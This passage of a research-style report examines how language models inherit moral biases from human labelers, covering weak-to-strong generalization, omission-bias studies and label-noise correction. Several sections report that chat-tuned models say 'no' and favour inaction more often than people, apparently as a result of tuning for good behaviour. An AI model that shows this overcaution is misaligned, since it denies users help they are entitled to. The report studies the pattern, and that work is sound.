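In the cases so far, a model avoids its labelers' errors because it has failed to learn something. Researchers have also asked whether a model can do better than its labels because it is already more capable than the people or programs that supplied them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023) introduced a setup in which a strong model, the student, is trained on the labels of a weaker one, the supervisor, to test whether the student surpasses the supervisor. The paper's main measure is the performance gap recovered. If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, a student trained on its labels 75 percent, and the same student trained on correct labels 90 percent, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap.

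Ideally, the student will use its own knowledge to work out the intended task and ignore the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warned that it might instead learn to predict what the supervisor would say, especially if the supervisor's errors are systematic and easy to learn. They found signs of this when the student was much stronger than the supervisor. As training continued, the student's accuracy, measured against the correct answers, fell even during the first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so memorizing individual labels can't explain the decline. They suggested that better early stopping or regularization might help.

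Later theory explains some of the successes. If the student can represent the correct function exactly, A is zero in the formula above, and the student improves on a single supervisor by ‖e_out‖², which equals the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. Li and Cai credit this result to earlier work by Charikar and colleagues.

Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, studied a simplified classification problem in which the weak labels are almost as bad as random guesses. They proved that, in the limit, the student either generalizes successfully or does no better than guessing. The successful case shows that a student can learn from very poor labels, but it is less informative about labels that are consistently wrong in the same way.

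Moral verdicts are a difficult case for weak-to-strong generalization. A large language model can easily represent a victim's nationality, the number of people hurt, or whether the agent acted, so limited capacity will not filter out a bias that depends on these features. The student's prior knowledge is also less independent of the labelers' errors than it would be in arithmetic, where its pretraining text contains many correct sums. The student learned about morality from text that people wrote, and if those people share the labelers' bias, the text supports the same wrong answer.

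### Omission bias in chatbots

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares general language models with people on realistic dilemmas. In the first experiment, described in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems about cooperation, as did 285 participants from a representative US sample. On the dilemmas, the models showed more omission bias (a preference for inaction) than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

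Unlike people, the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on it. Answering "no" to both is contradictory. A second experiment with 474 new participants reworded the dilemmas, and a third used everyday conflicts from Reddit. The models showed both biases each time, while people's answers stayed relatively stable.

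These models date from 2024. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested newer ones on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and a friend can put it out of its misery. In the first version, the friend is waiting for your word, and the question is whether you will tell them to do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop them. Answering "no" means doing nothing in both versions, but the friend kills the deer only in the second. A model that answers "no" to both counts as showing omission bias, and one that answers "yes" to both counts as showing action bias.

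| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

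In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model has less omission bias. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, found that larger models were also usually less affected by biases outside morality. They tested 45 models on eight general biases, such as anchoring on the first number mentioned, and got biased answers in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases.

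In a supplementary test, Lee and colleagues measured rates of 25.2 percent for GLM-4.6, 22.0 for DeepSeek Chat, 17.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 11.9 for Grok 4.3 and 6.0 for GPT-4o. Qwen3.5 and Grok 4.3 are the most recent models in the studies discussed here. None of these studies covers the leading models of autumn 2026.

On OMIT, GPT-4o answered "yes" to both versions slightly more often than "no" to both. This is surprising because it was one of the four models in which Cheung and colleagues found a strong preference for inaction. The difference may come from the choice of scenarios or the wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can change models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences are not robust.

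OMIT can't show whether the models are more biased than people, because no people took the test. It also can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", since "no" always means inaction. Some people would defend answering "no" twice. Someone who believes she should neither order the deer's death nor interfere with her friend isn't necessarily confused. Lee and colleagues say their measure doesn't imply that action or inaction is better.

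Even with human data, the comparison would need care. Suppose 45 percent of labelers want the deer killed in both versions, 45 percent want it spared in both, and 10 percent always prefer to do nothing. Then 55 percent answer "no" to each version, and a model that perfectly predicts the answers to each version would give "no" as its top answer to both. OMIT would count the model as biased on this scenario, although only a tenth of the labelers are. Sampling at temperature 1 would not fix this, because two independent draws would both be "no" 30 percent of the time. The training labels record how many people chose each answer to each version, but not which answers came from people who were consistent across the two.

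Lee and colleagues selected disputed scenarios, where this effect is strongest. They had GPT-4.1 mini answer in the style of five schools of moral philosophy and kept a scenario only if two schools consistently favored opposite outcomes. The eight models answered "no" twice on about 30 percent of the selected scenarios, compared with 17 percent of a random sample from the full set. This difference is consistent with a stronger effect in disputed scenarios, although disagreement among five simulated philosophers is only a rough guide to disagreement among people.

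The prompt also made a large difference. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, their average omission bias fell from 30.0 to 14.0 percent, but their action bias rose from 6.2 to 14.3 percent. When Lee and colleagues asked them to imagine the reversed situation first, omission bias rose to 56.7 percent. The models had learned the same things from people in every condition, so a single measured rate doesn't show how much bias they inherited.

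### Pronouns and irrelevant details

Other studies change details that should not matter. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) rewrote 550 first-person sentences, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", in 26 ways each, changing the pronoun, the number of people or their gender. Nine models from the Grok, GPT, Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral families then classified all 14,850 sentences, including the originals, as fair or unfair.

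The most accurate model, Grok 4 Fast, was 19.6 percent more likely to call a sentence fair when the sentence described one non-binary person in the third person, and 22.9 percent more likely to call a sentence unfair when the sentence addressed a group of men as "you". Across the models, verdicts were most favorable for non-binary subjects and least favorable for men.

Fernandes and colleagues used temperature 0, so these gaps are between the models' most likely answers, and the underlying probabilities may differ by much less. The weakest model was right only 53 percent of the time on a balanced set, barely better than chance. The original labelers judged only the "I" versions, so there is no human gap to compare with the models'.

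Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models on dilemmas involving protected attributes across 50,400 trials and found significant biases in all of them. Open-source models leaned more strongly toward marginalized groups, the opposite of what one would expect if models simply absorbed traditional prejudices from their sources. Tuning against prejudice may have overcorrected, but neither study compared the same model before and after tuning.

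Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short emotional passages or pictures before moral questions. A passage might describe something pleasant, like a picnic, or unpleasant, like a foul smell. Some psychology experiments report that such things affect people too, for instance that smelling cinnamon rolls makes them more helpful. The researchers tested 60 distractors on Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1, and measured the models' answer probabilities, not just their top answers.

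Unpleasant passages lowered Llama's probability of choosing the moral action by more than 30 percent on average, even in clear-cut cases. Neutral and pleasant passages also lowered it. The difference between unpleasant and neutral passages was at most a little over 10 percent in any model, so most of Llama's drop came from adding text of any kind. When judging other people's conduct, Qwen3 called acts wrong over 15 percent more often after unpleasant passages than after neutral ones, while GPT-4.1's judgments did not change significantly.

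Shaw and colleagues point out that the direction of the effect matches the human experiments. This is weak evidence that the model inherited the effect from its labelers. A model could learn it from verdicts only if the training descriptions mentioned the smell or the picnic that influenced the labeler, and they normally don't. A more likely explanation is that unpleasant words make other unpleasant words more probable.

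### Moral content that annotators missed

Models sometimes outperform people on related tasks. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick read tweets, news excerpts and Reddit comments and decide which moral values each expressed, such as care or loyalty. Nearly 700 people had already annotated the texts, which numbered more than 100,000. On average, annotators missed 52.7 percent of the values that were present, while the models missed 19.4 percent. The models were somewhat more likely to report a value that was absent, doing so 16.1 percent of the time compared with 10.1 percent for annotators.

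Skorski and Landowska had no outside standard for which values were present, so they inferred them from the annotators' answers, using a statistical model that weights each annotator by estimated reliability. Most of the human misses in these figures are therefore values that other annotators caught. If every annotator missed a value and a language model found it, the method would tend to count that as the language model's mistake. The figures show that the language models miss fewer values than a typical annotator, but not that they find the values annotators as a group tend to miss.

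Skorski and Landowska also asked an independent expert about posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the annotators. The expert agreed with the models in most cases, including some where no annotator had marked anything. This is better evidence that the models corrected errors the annotators shared, though it comes from one expert and a selected set of posts. It is also easier to check whether a post appeals to loyalty than whether loyalty excuses a lie.

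A model can also predict a human bias without reproducing it in its own verdicts. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a witness to a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, judged whether reporting the crime is right, predicted whether people would report it, and decided whether they would report it themselves. All six predicted that people report friends and family less often. But they nearly always judged reporting to be right, and their own decisions were closer to that judgment than to their predictions.

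This doesn't show that the models are less partial than their labelers. People, too, often approve of reporting a crime but would protect a brother who committed it. A model trained on both kinds of statement could reproduce each accurately. The wording of the question therefore matters for developers, because the same chatbot may answer "Is this wrong?" and "Would most people call this wrong?" differently. A predictor trained only on verdicts has learned to answer the second question.

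### Inheritance when the training data are undisclosed

A general-purpose chatbot learns from web text, example conversations, human ratings and rules its developer chose. Companies rarely publish all of these, so researchers usually can't identify a group of labelers whose bias they could compare with the chatbot's.

The source of a bias is easier to identify when a model differs from people than when it matches them. The participants in Cheung and colleagues' experiments did not favor "no", so the models are unlikely to have learned to favor it from people's answers to such dilemmas. The models might have inherited part of their preference for inaction, but not the part that exceeds people's. The decline with model size in OMIT is ambiguous because there is no human rate to compare it with. A larger model should come closer to its labelers, but if 30 percent of people would answer "no"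 twice, then Llama 3.1 70B, at 11 percent, has fallen below the human rate.

Cheung and colleagues' last experiment gives the most direct evidence of where the biases come from. It compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases. The version with only pretraining showed neither, and neither did Centaur, which researchers had tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). Dolan quotes Maximilian Maier, one of Cheung's colleagues, as saying that efforts to make the model behave well as a chatbot "induced the biases documented in our paper".

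That conclusion is plausible and fits the arithmetic of a mild preference for caution. But the comparison involves only one family of models, and a pretrained model that answered at random would also show no overall preference for inaction or for "no". The result for Centaur is harder to dismiss because, of the three versions, it is the closest to a moral-judgment predictor. It was tuned to predict people's answers, and it did not acquire a preference for "no" that people lack. People do have some omission bias, however, so a perfect predictor of their verdicts should have shown a little of it.

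## How far labels can be corrected for shared bias

A developer who finds an inherited bias can try to remove it by correcting the labels or by changing how the model learns from them. Existing methods remove some labeling errors very well, but they can't remove a bias that most labelers share unless the developer adds information that the labels don't contain.

### Two explanations for the same labels

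Suppose labelers rate an injury 7 when the victim belongs to their group and 5.5 when the victim is an outsider. The injury may really be less grave when the victim is an outsider, in which case the labelers are unbiased, or it may be equally grave and the labelers discount outsiders by 1.5 points.

| Explanation | Correct rating for an outsider | Shared bias | Average label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers are unbiased | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
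| Labelers discount outsiders | 7 | −1.5 | 5.5 |

The probability of any set of ratings depends on the sum c(x) + b(x) and on how individual labelers vary around it. The sum is the same in both rows, and the variation can be the same too. If it is, any given dataset has the same probability under both explanations, so a method that uses only the labels will give the same results whichever explanation is true.

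This limits how accurate any such method can be. A method that rates the outsider's injury a has an error of |a − 5.5| if the labelers are unbiased and |a − 7| if they discount outsiders. These errors add up to at least 1.5, so at least one of them is 0.75 or more. More labels don't lower this minimum. A developer who gives four-to-one odds that the labelers discount outsiders should give the same odds after seeing a million ratings.

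Most readers will find it absurd that an injury matters less because the victim is foreign, but their confidence comes from a moral view about nationality, not from the ratings. If the outsiders were animals, each explanation would have many defenders.

### Inferring preferences from irrational behavior

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a similar result about inferring what people want from what they do. It describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior and contains all of the person's biases. For any behavior, every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces it, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always output that behavior.

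For moral labels, the correct ratings correspond to the reward function and the labelers' errors to the planner. Any choice of correct ratings c(x) fits the labels perfectly if the error b(x) is set to the labelers' average rating minus c(x). Observing more behavior doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity is not enough to choose between explanations of human behavior that fit equally well. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Reversing the sign of both leaves the behavior unchanged and adds very little to the program. A theory in which labelers are usually right is therefore about as simple as one in which they are usually wrong and the opposite verdicts are correct.

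They also conjecture that any account of human biases that people would find reasonable is more complex than some absurd alternatives. Their arguments are mostly qualitative. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so an accurate account would need many such details. These arguments are less convincing than the theorem, because a complex account could still be the shortest way to generate complex behavior.

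A developer can rule out the reversed verdicts by assuming that labelers are usually right. But this assumption also allows the theory that they are always right, with b(x) = 0 everywhere. Hardly any theory is simpler, and a developer who treats a model trained on uncorrected labels as a source of correct verdicts in effect accepts it.

Knowing how people reached their verdicts might help correct the labels. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want to win money or to flatter her opponent by losing to him. She would call to win if her cards made her think she was ahead, and to lose if his confidence made her think she was behind. Knowing her reasoning would therefore reveal her goal. Labelers' reasons can likewise expose a misreading. But if a labeler explains a low rating by saying that the victim was foreign, the developer still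 has to decide whether that is a good reason.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a related argument about building systems that do better than people. He argues that finding out what a person wants would still be an open problem even with unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. A perfectly accurate model of the person only imitates the person. To do better, a developer needs a model of the person's mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair". He accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks such as driving, but doubts they would work for designing a city.

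Some researchers, including Rohin Shah (interviewed by Filan, 2020), have tried to learn people's biases and goals together. Such attempts need assumptions too. For example, in one project that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the researchers started with a planner that was rational except for random noise and let it adapt to the observed behavior.

### Correcting for random flips

If labelers' only errors are random slips, the model of mistakes can be very simple. Let s be the share of labelers who mean to answer "wrong", and let e be the probability that a slip turns an answer into its opposite. A random click does this half of the time, so the earlier formula for random clicks applies with ρ = 2e:

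q = (1 − 2e)s + e

and solving for s gives

s = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

If 20 percent of verdicts flip at random, an observed 70 percent share of "wrong" verdicts implies that 83 percent of labelers meant to answer "wrong", since (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6 is about 0.83. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves a more general formula that allows different flip rates for "wrong" and "acceptable". This formula also corrects for the labelers who always click "acceptable". They lowered the share of "wrong" from 55 to 44 percent when they supplied a fifth of all verdicts, and dividing 44 percent by 0.8 recovers the original 55 percent.

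*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) describes two ways to build the correction into training. Forward correction applies the flips to the model's prediction before computing the loss. With a flip rate of 20 percent, a prediction of 0.83 becomes 0.70, so if 70 percent of the labels are "wrong", the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.83. Backward correction changes the loss for each label. At the same flip rate, the loss for a "wrong" label becomes 4/3 of the usual loss for "wrong" minus 1/3 of the usual loss for "acceptable". The effects of the flips then cancel on average.

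In the paper's experiments, corrected models came within a few percentage points of models trained on clean data, and forward correction often did better. The result depended on good estimates of the flip rates. In one test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, poor estimates removed most of the gain.

Correction also magnifies the sampling error, because it divides by 1 − 2e. With 100 labels, the corrected share of 83 percent has a standard error of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 3.7 if nobody had slipped, so a developer would need about four times as many labels for the same precision. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) argues more generally that noise reduces the information in each label and that correcting the training objective doesn't restore it.

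Random label flips leave the top answer unchanged, a property Zhu and colleagues call immunity. The correction therefore matters only when people use the probabilities.

The developer can estimate the flip rate by asking the same people twice. If each answer flips independently 20 percent of the time, a labeler's two answers will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 percent of the time. But people with a stable bias give the same answer both times, so asking twice does not detect the bias.

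Applying the correction to a shared bias makes the labels less accurate. In the 1,000-case test, 70 percent of labelers gave the incorrect verdict on the 200 biased cases. Correcting for a 20 percent flip rate would raise that share to 83 percent.

### Flip rates that depend on the case

A shared bias can also be described as flipping, with a rate e(x) that depends on the case. Here s is the share of labelers who would say "wrong" without the bias. Each case has its own s and its own e, but the labels reveal only the one number q. An observed share of 0.70 is compatible with very different combinations:

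| Assumed flip rate | Implied share of "wrong" before flipping |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 30% | 100% |
| 70% | 0% |
| 80% | 17% |

Suppose 70 percent of labelers call an act wrong, and a shared bias flips each labeler's verdict with the same probability. If that probability is 30 percent, everyone would have said "wrong" without the bias, but if it is 70 percent, nobody would have. The developer needs another source to know which rate applies to this case.

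Single labels can't determine the flip rate, even when it is the same for every case. An 80/20 split could be real disagreement or a unanimous opinion with a fifth of the answers flipped. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) states the general result that, without further structural assumptions, the labels fit more than one combination of flip rates and correct answers. A developer could determine the flip rate using a few cases whose correct verdict is beyond dispute. If 80 percent of labelers condemn an act of gratuitous torture, for instance, the other 20 percent probably answered by mistake. But this gives the flip rate only for torture cases and doesn't reveal a bias that appears only when the offender is a tourist.

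*Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) explains why varying error rates are much harder to learn than constant ones. The developer of a yes-or-no predictor has to estimate two numbers if the rates are constant, but two functions of the whole description if they vary. As its title suggests, the paper's method uses confidence scores as additional information. These scores might help with cases that labelers find hard to read, but they may not help correct a prejudice, because people can be very confident in one.

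Other methods restrict how the flip rate can vary. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists some of the assumptions researchers have made, such as an upper limit on the flip rate or noise that depends only on parts of the input. *MIND* (2026) assumes that a few hidden error types combine to produce the noise in each case. This could reasonably describe moral labels, with favoritism as one type and misreading as another. But if a method found a pattern in how labels vary with nationality, researchers would still need a reason to classify that pattern as error.

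The most common assumption in label correction rules out the kind of shared bias at issue here. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) assumes that every label has less than a one-half chance of being flipped. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two flip rates to add up to less than 1 on every case, not just on average. Both conditions are plausible for blurry photographs, but they fail wherever a bias leads most labelers to the wrong answer whichever answer is correct, as it does on the 200 biased cases.

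Collecting several labels per case helps, but not enough to correct shared bias. *InstanT* (2023) states a theorem that three informative labels are necessary and sufficient to identify the flip rates of a case. To see how this could work, suppose a developer has many similar cases, each labeled by three people who err independently. The developer can calculate the share of cases that received zero, one, two or three labels of "wrong". Because the four shares must add up to 100 percent, only three are independent. That is enough to solve for three unknowns, which are the proportion of acts that really are wrong and the two flip rates. Two labels per case would give only two independent shares, too few to solve for all three.

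Even so, the solution is unique only up to swapping the labels, which *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) defines as exchanging 0 and 1. Suppose 22 percent of the cases received three "wrong" labels, 34 percent two, 29 percent one and 15 percent none. We would expect these shares if 60 percent of the acts are wrong and each labeler is right 70 percent of the time, but also if 40 percent of the acts are wrong and each labeler is right 30 percent of the time. Because the shares can't distinguish these two explanations, developers usually choose between them by assuming that most labelers are right.

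### Weighting labelers by agreement

Some labelers are more reliable than others, so a developer may want to give their verdicts more weight. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method in 1979. A simplified version for yes-or-no verdicts works as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each labeler's accuracy as the share of cases on which they match it.
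3. Recompute the answers by a weighted vote, in which a labeler with accuracy a has weight log(a / (1 − a)).
4. Repeat the last two steps until the answers stop changing.

The full method estimates separate error rates for each correct answer. Both versions are good at removing careless labelers. Someone who clicks at random matches the majority about half the time and gets a weight near zero. Someone with an unusual bias also loses influence.

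Suppose ten people judge 100 cases. On 60 of them, all ten give the correct verdict. On the other 40, the same seven people share a bias and give the incorrect verdict, while the other three give the correct one. The majority verdict therefore matches the seven on all 100 cases and the three on 60. We add one match and one mismatch to each person's record to avoid infinite weights.

| | Each of the seven | Each of the three |
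|---|---|---|
| Matches with the majority | 100 | 60 |
| Weight | 4.62 | 0.40 |
| Group's share of the total weight | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The three people who were right start with 30 percent of the vote and end with less than 4 percent. The weighted vote gives the same answers as the majority, so the procedure stops there. The weighting also makes the result look more certain, since the incorrect verdicts now win by about 96 to 4 instead of 70 to 30.

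Using agreement among labelers to correct their labels assumes that, given the correct answer, they err independently. If so, seven people would almost never make the same 40 mistakes, and their agreement is strong evidence that they are right. But labelers who share a bias can agree just as closely on wrong answers.

A small audit could correct this panel's labels. Suppose the developer draws 20 of the 100 cases at random, decides the correct verdicts by an outside standard, and finds that 8 are among the biased ones. Weighting the labelers by their accuracy on those 20 cases gives each of the seven biased labelers a weight of 0.37 and each of the other three a weight of 3.04. The three now outvote the seven by 9.1 to 2.6 on all the biased cases, including the 32 that the developer didn't audit. This works only because some labelers were right on those cases. If all ten had shared the bias,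 no set of positive weights would have changed the result.

Developers also use agreement to decide whom to hire. Lourie and colleagues vetted the crowdworkers for their Dilemmas dataset with Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE), which scores workers' reliability by how well they agree with one another. A low score is good evidence of carelessness on easy pairs, but it may also reflect better judgment on pairs where most workers share a bias. Screening workers beforehand also keeps the verdicts of those who failed out of the dataset, so nobody can give those verdicts more weight later.

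### Models of individual labelers

Another approach keeps each person's verdicts separate and trains the model to predict them individually. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) did this in *Learning Moral Diversity* with 35,108 tweets, most of them labeled by three or four of 23 trained annotators. For each of five moral values, such as care or loyalty, the annotators marked whether a tweet expressed the virtue, the corresponding vice or neither. They were identifying moral content in text, which is related to judging acts but not the same.

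The language model BERT turns a tweet into three scores, one for each possible answer. The simpler version of the method then adds a number specific to the annotator to each score and converts the sums to probabilities, which predict that annotator's answer. Someone who often sees vice, for instance, has a positive number for "vice". A more flexible version gives each annotator a separate set of weights on 256 features of the text.

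| Model | Macro F1 on individual labels |
|---|---|
| BERT without information about the annotator | 62.6 |
| Three numbers per annotator | 66.8 |
| Separate weights per annotator | 72.8 |

The improvement shows that part of the disagreement was consistent and therefore predictable. Some of the annotators' tendencies depended on the subject. Two annotators leaned the same way on care but in opposite directions on fairness. The scores measure agreement with each annotator's own labels, so they do not show which annotators were right.

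In the simpler version, as with the severity of the news-summary raters, the labels determine the annotators' numbers only relative to one another. To settle on one solution, Ren and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the average of these numbers toward zero. Any bias that all the annotators share therefore ends up in the tweet's score. Suppose three townspeople rate a queue-jumping tourist 5, 6 and 7, and the correct rating is 4. A model of this kind would assign them personal tendencies of −1, 0 and +1 and give the tourist a rating of 6.

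Many applications need a single verdict. Ren and colleagues produced one by predicting how each of the 23 annotators would label a tweet and averaging the probabilities. The simpler version of their model matched the combined human labels about as well as ordinary BERT, but the more flexible version did substantially worse. They attribute this to noise, since the model had to guess how annotators would label tweets on topics they had never labeled.

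Models that predict each labeler's verdicts separately are still useful for correction because they preserve minority views. If an audit shows that three of ten labelers judge tourists fairly, a developer can use such a model to predict those three people's verdicts on new cases, which a model trained on majority verdicts could not do.

### Equal treatment of paired cases

A more direct method is to require the model to give the same verdict on two versions of a case. Goel and colleagues did this by averaging their model's predictions over both orders of the two groups. Nobody thinks the order should matter, so averaging doesn't require an estimate of why it does or by how much.

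The same step works for tourists and neighbors. If the model rates queue-jumping by tourists 6 and by neighbors 4, it can report the average, 5, for both. The developer can also add a penalty of λ(f₁ − f₀)² to the squared-error loss of each pair, where f₁ and f₀ are the two predictions. With one average label for each version, the gap of 2 points shrinks to

2 / (1 + 2λ)

A penalty weight of λ = 2 leaves a gap of 0.4. Removing the gap entirely makes each prediction differ from the labelers' average by one point, so the squared error on the labels rises by 1. A developer who uses this method can therefore expect predictions to agree less with the labels.

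Equal treatment removes the gap between two ratings but may leave both at the wrong level. If the correct rating for queue-jumping is 4, the averaged rating of 5 is still too high for tourists and is now too high for neighbors. In the pool with 80 percent of its labelers from group A, averaging the ratings for victims from A, B and C gives 6.0 for each, one point below the correct rating of 7. The developer could instead use the neighbor's rating for both versions, but only after deciding that labelers judge neighbors without bias.

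The method also corrects only the biases that somebody has named. A model might learn to rate injuries in hostels lower because many of the victims there are foreign. It would pass every test that swaps only the victim's nationality, so the developer would need a second set of pairs, with the setting changed, to detect the bias.

To correct for scope insensitivity, the developer has to require ratings to differ with the scale of the outcome by whatever amount the chosen standard sets. A rule that acts and omissions be rated equally would be even more contentious, because it would build in one side of the philosophical dispute over whether doing harm is worse than allowing it.

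Goel and colleagues suggest editing the part of the network that they associated with the penalty for criminals, instead of rebalancing the whole dataset. They did not test the proposal. Someone would also have to decide that criminal records should not count, and the participants in the kidney surveys disagreed about that.

### Whose moral view the correction uses

One may object that a developer who forces equal treatment only replaces the labelers' moral view with their own, since calling the labelers biased doesn't show that the developer is right.

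Correcting labels by assuming equal treatment requires a moral premise. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their theorem to David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. But a developer who uses the uncorrected predictions as moral guidance also relies on a moral premise, that the labelers' shared bias is zero, which is often less plausible than the premise of equal treatment.

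The premise used to correct the labels can be narrow. Someone who declares nationality irrelevant, for example, still relies on the labelers to judge how severe each injury is. Other people can read that declaration and dispute it, which is much harder with a bias spread over a million verdicts.

The developer can also take the premise from the labelers' own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people regularly judge one another to be irrational and that these judgments often agree, so people must share some assumptions about what counts as a mistake. For example, forcing a model to ignore race, gender and wealth would apply a principle that most participants in the kidney surveys endorsed, even where their verdicts departed from it.

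This reply assumes that people's general principles are more trustworthy than their verdicts on particular cases, which is not always true. Someone may endorse a rule such as "ignore where the offender comes from" and then notice that a tourist could not have known the local custom for queuing. The lower standard for tourists is then justified, and forcing equal verdicts would remove a legitimate distinction. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that participants in a study of rational choice sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. It is therefore safer to show labelers both versions with their own verdicts and ask whether they want to change the rule or the verdicts.

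This will not always produce agreement. If half the labelers think a criminal record should count against a patient and half do not, the developer has to choose, and the objection applies in full. The developer can still publish the choice and report the model's verdicts with and without the constraint, so users can see which answers depend on it.
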